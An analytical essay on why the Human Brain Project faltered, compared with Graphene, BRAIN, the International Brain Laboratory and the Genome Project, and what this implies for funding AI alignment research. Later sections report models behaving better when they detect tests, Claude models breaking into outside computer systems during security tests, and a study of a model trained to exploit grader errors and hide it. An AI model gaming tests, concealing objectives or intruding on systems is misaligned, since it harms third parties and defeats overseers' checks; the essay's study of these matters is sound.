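| Project | Main aim | Agreed test for the whole project | Who chose the work | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | Simulate and understand the brain, treat its diseases and build computing platforms | No | Three leaders at first, then several boards | Boycott threat in its first year |
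| Graphene Flagship | Bring graphene into use | No | A loosely coordinated network | Complaints about slow results |
| BRAIN Initiative | Develop tools for studying the brain | No | Funding agencies, through peer review | Widespread doubts at the start |
| International Brain Laboratory | Record a mouse's brain activity during one task | Largely | The member laboratories together | None of any size |
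| Human Genome Project | Read the sequence of human DNA | Yes | Public funding agencies | Strong doubts at the start |

The Graphene Flagship is the closest match to the HBP. The European Commission selected both projects in the same contest, funded them over the same decade on the same grant schedule, and gave them almost the same amount, €401 million for the Graphene Flagship and €406 million for the HBP.

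The Graphene Flagship's overall goal was no easier to test. FLAG-ERA (2017), the network of national funders that supported both projects, summed it up as taking graphene "from the realm of academic laboratories into European society". A single product, such as a tennis racket, would fit that description, and so would a whole new industry. In Physics Today's *Europe’s experiment in funding graphene research is paying off* (2021), Kinaret said he had long promised a nice dinner to anyone who could come up with a measurable, meaningful key performance indicator, and it seems nobody has.

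Graphene is usually counted as more successful than the HBP. By September 2022 it had 346 patent filings, 83 of which had led to patents, while the HBP ended with 92 filings and 12 patents. Graphene also had 17 spin-off companies and 106 products. According to Frégnac's summary of its final report, it delivered 60–70% of the applications it had promised. The patent counts overstate Graphene's lead a little, because companies are more likely to patent a new material than a brain atlas.

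The economic figures need more care. The Graphene Flagship (2023) commissioned a study from WifOR, a German research institute, which estimated that the project had added €5.8 billion to Europe's economy and helped create 81,622 jobs. The Flagship advertised this as 14.5 times what the Commission had invested. But total investment was €1.4 billion, so the gain was about four times the investment. Spending €1.4 billion on almost anything else would also have produced some of that gain.

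Frégnac quotes lower figures from WifOR of €3.8 billion and 38,400 jobs for the 27 EU countries between 2014 and 2030. These figures leave out the United Kingdom, where researchers first isolated graphene, and depend partly on forecasts. Nobody has published a similar study of the HBP.

Kinaret's own estimate was more modest but also questionable. He told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* that the spin-offs had attracted about €130 million in private funding, which one could perhaps call a 30% return on the Commission's money. But that funding is another investment, and the investors could still lose it. Terrance Barkan, who runs a graphene trade association, told Physics Today that the Flagship had supported innovation well but that its commercial results were weaker than one would expect.

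Even with these doubts, Graphene shows that a vague goal, two-year grants and a funder that likes big promises do not always lead to a revolt. Why it avoided one is less clear. Its researchers were developing uses for a material they could already make, while the HBP's researchers lacked basic knowledge about the brain. Graphene also had no single dominant leader, and by 2021 about half of its partners came from industry. Companies can decide for themselves whether a better battery is worth selling, so Graphene did not need all its members to agree on what success meant.

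When President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, a few months before the HBP began, many American neuroscientists reacted much as European ones did to the HBP. They thought the initiative's goals were vague and perhaps unattainable, and that it was likely to draw money away from other research.

The two funders handled this differently. Scientific American reported that the Americans put the programme on hold and appointed 15 leading brain researchers, who defined it over a year of public workshops. Their 2014 plan allowed about five years to develop tools and another five to make discoveries with them. Teams then competed for grants through ordinary peer review, so they didn't have to accept one another's theories of the brain, and no group of three scientists could remove a whole field from the programme.

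BRAIN's overall aim was no easier to assess than the HBP's. But each team proposed something specific that reviewers could judge, and one failure did not put the rest at risk. The programme could also include well-defined projects. In December 2023, for example, researchers it had supported published a catalogue of the cell types in the whole mouse brain.

The comparison with BRAIN supports open planning and peer review, but money may also have mattered. According to The Conversation, BRAIN had received more than $3 billion by 2022, three times the HBP's funding, but that counts the €1 billion the HBP was supposed to get. BRAIN had more than four times the €607 million the HBP did get. A richer programme can satisfy more of its critics, and BRAIN did not ask other countries to pay half the cost. BRAIN has not produced a general theory of the brain either.

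**The International Brain Laboratory** is Frégnac's example of a team that works. In his account, 22 laboratories and 50 lead scientists chose to study a single task, in which a mouse makes decisions based on what it sees and on past rewards. Mainen and Pouget, who organised the open letter, were among the founders, so it also tests what two of the HBP's main critics would do differently.

In September 2025 the group published a map of activity across the mouse brain during this task. Twelve of its laboratories recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Because every mouse did the same task, the laboratories could combine their recordings in a way the HBP rarely could. They found activity related to the animal's movements almost everywhere in the brain.

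This was a clear result that other scientists could check and reuse. It shows that independent laboratories can work together on basic neuroscience if they agree on a narrow enough goal. But the group never tried to build supercomputers or treat patients, so its work does not show how to run a project of the HBP's size. The map also does not explain how a mouse makes a decision, so a project that meets a well-defined goal can still be a long way from understanding the brain.

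**The Human Genome Project** had the clearest goal of the four. In 1990, researchers set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. They could count how many they had read, and they agreed that a finished sequence should have no more than one error in 10,000 letters. According to Scientific American, the project took 13 years and cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars.

Markram was right that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project, and early opposition does not mean a project will fail. But the Human Genome Project produced a result its critics could check. Its work was also easy to divide, because laboratories could work on different stretches of DNA and combine the results at the end.

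However, the Human Genome Project's goal was feasible as well as clear. Scientists could already read DNA when the project began and mainly had to do it faster and more cheaply, whereas nobody knew how to measure everything that a simulation of the human brain would need. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much clarity helped and how much feasibility did. Even after sequencing the genome, biologists still had to work out what most of it does, which was a separate and much longer task.

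### Are unclear goals enough?

Comparing five projects cannot prove what caused the HBP's trouble, because the projects differ in too many ways and writers usually pick them with a lesson already in mind. The lack of a revolt also doesn't prove that a project's science is good, since scientists have little reason to complain about a project that keeps paying them. But a few cases can help rule out explanations. Unclear goals alone don't explain the HBP's revolt, since Graphene and BRAIN also lacked an agreed test of success and neither faced a threatened boycott.

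The revolt makes more sense as the result of both unclear goals and concentrated power. The HBP had never settled how much of its work was neuroscience, so its leaders could drop cognitive research and still say they were following the plan. They also dominated the board, which let them make the cut despite strong opposition. A more independent board might have kept the subproject, since nearly half the project opposed the cut. The neuroscientists would still have had doubts about the simulation, but they would not have had their most immediate reason to write to the Commission.

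A clearer goal might also have prevented the revolt. If the HBP's leaders had described it from the start as a computing project, many neuroscientists would never have joined, and those who did would have known what to expect. But the project might then have lost the funding contest, because much of its appeal came from promising to understand the brain and cure its diseases.

Neither change would have produced a simulated human brain, because neuroscientists lacked the data and the theory.

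Unclear goals best explain the disagreement when the project ended. By 2023 the old leaders and the original simulation goal were both gone, but people still could not agree on whether the project had succeeded, because they had never agreed on what it was for.

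## How far the case applies to funding for AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, like the neuroscientists of the HBP, do not agree on how they would know that they had succeeded. Some of them want governments and companies to spend far more on the field, and the HBP looks like a warning against doing so. As an argument, the warning has three steps:

1. Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution.
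2. A large, centrally directed programme needs a target, because its managers have to decide what to pay for.
3. The managers will therefore fix on a target too early, or reward whatever they can count.

The HBP did both at different times. Markram aimed for a simulation before anyone knew how much detail it needed, and the later project counted users and institutions. But the second step of the argument holds only when the funder sets the target. The BRAIN Initiative spent far more than the HBP without giving everyone the same target, because each team proposed its own. So even if the argument works, it counts against directed funding, not large funding in general.

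### Is alignment preparadigmatic?

*Pre-paradigmatic*, the research group Dovetail's short explanation of how it uses the term, notes that people often describe alignment as preparadigmatic. The independent researcher John Wentworth has told newcomers to expect to put a lot of effort into explaining how they see the problem, because the field has no shared view of it.

The disagreement affects what people accept as evidence. Some researchers want a mathematical theory of how agents form and keep goals. Others train models to behave well and test whether they do. A third group tries to read a model's aims from its internal workings, and a fourth assumes that a model may be untrustworthy and looks for ways to stop it doing damage. A model that passes every behavioural test would be a good result for the second group but might not reassure the first or the third.

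Other researchers think the label is misleading. Kuhn based his ideas on historical case studies of sciences, while alignment is partly engineering and aims to make a particular kind of system safe. The label also fits some parts of the field better than others. Researchers who study the inside of AI models can test their predictions on real systems, which is harder for those who theorise about systems that nobody has built.

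Dovetail adds that researchers broadly agree on which problems the field needs to solve, though they lack a shared way of solving them. This matters because Kuhn thought that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that supporters of rival approaches also consider important. A funder who takes this view can ask whether a result would impress researchers who favour a different approach, without waiting for everyone to agree on a theory.

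The first step of the argument is therefore about half right. Many HBP members disagreed about their project's purpose, whereas alignment researchers mostly agree on what they want to prevent, but not on what would show they had prevented it.

### Five reviews in thirteen months

The clearest evidence of this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Claude's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

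METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed with the conclusion. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

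That record is good evidence about everyday behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how a model would behave in a rare situation, because a model that misbehaves only then could also go for weeks without an incident.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used eight claims to make its case on misalignment, including that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also listed ways it could be wrong, including more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believed and sudden changes in larger models.

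Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

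These two judgements are consistent, because a model that cannot do much damage is fairly safe whether or not it is aligned. But a low risk rating based on limited capability provides little evidence about whether alignment research is working, and the reason for the rating will weaken as models improve.

Frégnac and the Commission's experts disagreed about the HBP's results because they judged the project against different goals. METR and Anthropic, by contrast, asked the same question and gave the same answer, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They needed a better way to measure the risk, which a clearer goal would not have provided.

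In November, METR published two more assessments, about how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold set in advance is close to a success criterion, but an outside reviewer could not tell with confidence whether the models had crossed this one. Anthropic had also changed the threshold since its previous report, which may have been sensible but makes the reports harder to compare, as the HBP's changing objectives did.

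### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies could limit their own progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he wanted the whole industry to share this measure.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and average −log *p* over a long text the model has not seen. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one half every time, its loss would be about 0.69 and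 its perplexity would be 2.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reached a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He suggested that developers agree not to cross such a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example was a replacement for today's practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

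One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. The loss per token is 0.70 if one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, and 0.56 if the other splits it into 125. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead easily fixes this. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that companies also train on different data, which is harder to correct for.

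Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with more basic objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, describes the three drawbacks in detail.

First, loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of ability, while o3 scored 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o, which had about the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

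OpenAI's figures support this objection. According to Mowshowitz, the company's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit on loss would not have covered it.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could, with almost no effort, make its model's loss worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggested in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would have a worse loss because it would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still considered perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and Davidmanheim thought it harder to game than most other plausible measures.

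The third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

This is an example of the third step of the argument. Researchers used the number for years to predict how strong a model would be, and it could become less useful once companies had a reason to change it. The more serious problem is that perplexity measures what a model can do, so even a perfect version would not show whether the model was aligned. Pachocki's proposal addressed alignment only through the milestone, which he left undefined. In a comment on Davidmanheim's article, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to resume. Of the three other things Kaplan wants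 companies to track, only their models' ability to evade monitoring is close to a test of alignment. The other two are the models' overall ability after training and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Still, the exchange compares well with the HBP. Pachocki admitted several weaknesses in his own measure, outsiders tested it with counterexamples, and a rival company published its figures about two weeks later. The HBP's scientists never argued so openly about how to measure their project before the results came in. Larsen and colleagues thought a limit on perplexity would be good and could work alongside other ways of slowing down, though they thought those other ways were better.

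### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The alignment project that most resembled the HBP was a team inside OpenAI. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. It put its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike in charge and promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

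They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies of it on the rest of the problem. To test their methods, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods detected the misalignment.

OpenAI also defined success as a solution backed by evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and AI safety. This is better than anything in Markram's public promises because it named outside judges. But those judges disagreed about what a solution looks like, so some might never have been convinced.

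| | Human Brain Project | Superalignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A simulated human brain, then a research infrastructure | A solution to the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence |
| Deadline | Ten years | Four years |
| Test | None that supporters and critics shared | Convincing other researchers |
| Who controlled the resources | A board that three leaders dominated | OpenAI's management |
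| Promised resources | About €1 billion | 20% of OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023 |
| Received resources | €607 million | Much less than promised, according to *Fortune* |
| End | Ran for ten years under new leaders | Dissolved after ten months |

The team did produce a good test for one part of its problem. People will eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and nobody can run that experiment yet. So Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a small model in place of the human. They had it label training examples for a much stronger model, mistakes included, and measured how much of the stronger model's ability survived:

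share recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scored 60%, and the strong model scored 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model would have closed three-quarters of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 taught by a model of about GPT-2's ability could perform roughly as well as GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Anyone with suitable models can repeat this experiment and see whether a new method does better, although a small model's mistakes may differ from those people would make.

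Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

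The Superalignment team ended before anyone could find out whether a four-year target for alignment was premature, so it provides little evidence on that question. Its leaders could not get what their employer had promised them, which is almost the opposite of Markram's problem of having too much control over his project's money. But both projects made the mistake of relying on support that was not guaranteed. The HBP's planned budget depended on national funders who had not committed themselves, and the Superalignment team depended on a promise that nobody outside OpenAI could enforce.

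### Public projects and the Alignment Project

People who call for a "CERN for AI" mean quite different things by it. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison for a plan to spend €20 billion on "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. The Commission later launched RAISE, a much smaller pilot that helps scientists in many fields use AI. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a third version, a new institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost tens of billions of euros.

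The first two kinds of project are fairly easy to test. Officials can see whether a computing centre is running and count the scientists who use it. EBRAINS passed these tests, but they would show nothing about alignment. The think tank's version is the most relevant, but it would need a definition of "trustworthy" that METR and Anthropic could both apply, and their reviews suggest that nobody has one yet. Until someone does, a funder could easily announce the third kind of project and then judge it by the tests for the first.

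Frégnac and Laurent objected that the HBP, unlike CERN, had no shared hypotheses to test. The same objection applies to alignment research. Academics often cannot afford to experiment on large models, so alignment researchers could share a supercomputer, but they would want to use it for very different things.

The British government has taken a different approach. Its AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners from several countries. The fund started with £15 million and offered computing power and grants, mostly of £50,000 to £1 million. It divided its call for proposals by type of problem, with sections on topics such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science, the internal workings of models, and controlling models that may be misaligned. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen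 its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

This fund looks much more like the BRAIN Initiative than the HBP. An expert in complexity theory can judge a proof without deciding whether complexity theory is the right approach to alignment. But dozens of good projects may not add up to a safe AI system. The fund is also small, at a little over half of what the EU paid for the HBP's first 30 months, and it could not pay for training a leading AI model. If the most important experiments need models of that size, grants like these will not be enough.

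### How alignment differs from neuroscience

Alignment researchers have complete access to the working systems they study, which the HBP's neuroscientists did not. They can copy a model exactly, run it thousands of times, change one part and record everything that happens inside it. They don't need to build a simulation first and then work out whether it resembles the real system, as the HBP had to with the brain.

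In 2026 Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

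It also shows the limits of having so much data. An earlier search of 141,000 records had missed one of the four incidents, and the larger search relied on Claude to check Claude's own behaviour. Even with a full record, people can disagree about what happened. According to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the wrong internet settings explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back. Similarly, Jonas and Kording could not work out how their microprocessor ran a program, even though they had a perfect copy of it.

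But alignment researchers, unlike neuroscientists, can address this by building a model with a known flaw and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to it, did not. This is the kind of test Jonas and Kording recommended. The same methods might still miss a flaw that arose by accident, which could be harder to recognise.

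Feedback is also much faster in alignment research than it was in the HBP. The Commission judged the HBP about every two years, and the epilepsy trial that began in 2019 has yet to report its main results. An alignment researcher can often test an idea within weeks, and can soon check whether an old method still works on a new model. The whole field is therefore less likely to spend ten years on a mistaken approach without noticing. But fast feedback helps least in predicting how a model more capable than any today would behave when it had a real chance to cause harm, which is what people worry about most.

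Alignment is harder to measure than the brain in one respect. An AI model, unlike a slice of rat cortex, may behave differently because it is being tested, so a better score can mean that the model has improved or that it has become better at spotting tests. An alignment project like the HBP that rewarded good scores could mistakenly fund better test-spotting.

Waiting also has different consequences in the two fields. Slow brain research harms patients, but the brain does not become harder to understand in the meantime. AI systems keep changing while alignment researchers work, and Pachocki expects current ways of checking models to get worse as the models improve. If a funder waited for the field to agree on a theory, the theory might come too late to be useful.

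The urgency of AI alignment weakens the case for caution more than any other difference from the Human Brain Project, but it does not support every kind of spending. If time is short, it is harder to recover from funding the wrong target, and a large project that hires most of the available researchers could delay the work that turns out to matter. Urgency is a reason to fund several approaches now, rather than to trust a single plan because it has a deadline.

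### Lessons that carry over

Staged funding still makes sense. The Commission could demand changes in 2015 because it had not yet signed the agreement for the HBP's later grants. An alignment programme could go further and publish a test before each stage, such as finding flaws that outsiders had planted in a model. Two-year stages may be too long for AI, but very short grants would repeat the problem Frégnac described, in which researchers left before finishing their work. A funder could avoid this by giving people long contracts and reviewing the research plan more often. Researchers would then keep their jobs even if a test showed that their approach did not work, so they would have less reason to hide the failure.

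The alignment field has already improved on the HBP's outside reviews in some ways. METR publishes under its own name, while the Commission kept the names of the HBP's reviewers secret in 2015. But METR still works on terms the companies agree to. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it did not remove anything. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much better access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is reasonable for a company, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the main reasons for them. A public funder could make access and publication conditions of a grant, at least for research that reveals little about how to build stronger models.

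The HBP's treatment of cognitive neuroscience is the best argument for supporting rival approaches. When its leaders removed that field from the project, they lost people who would have used the platforms and people who would have noticed what the models could not explain. In alignment, rivals are directly useful because one team can try to break another team's method, as in the planted-flaw experiment. A programme run by supporters of one approach would have less reason to pay for such attempts, and its managers might not recognise the most important failures.

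The Human Brain Project case does not justify a ban on large alignment projects. Some alignment experiments need more computing power than small grants can buy, and shared computers, data and test models would be useful to researchers with very different views. EBRAINS shows that a large project can build such shared tools. Funders of a large alignment project could judge its tools by whether researchers use them and what they discover with them, and judge its claims about alignment separately, with tests that rival researchers had helped to design.
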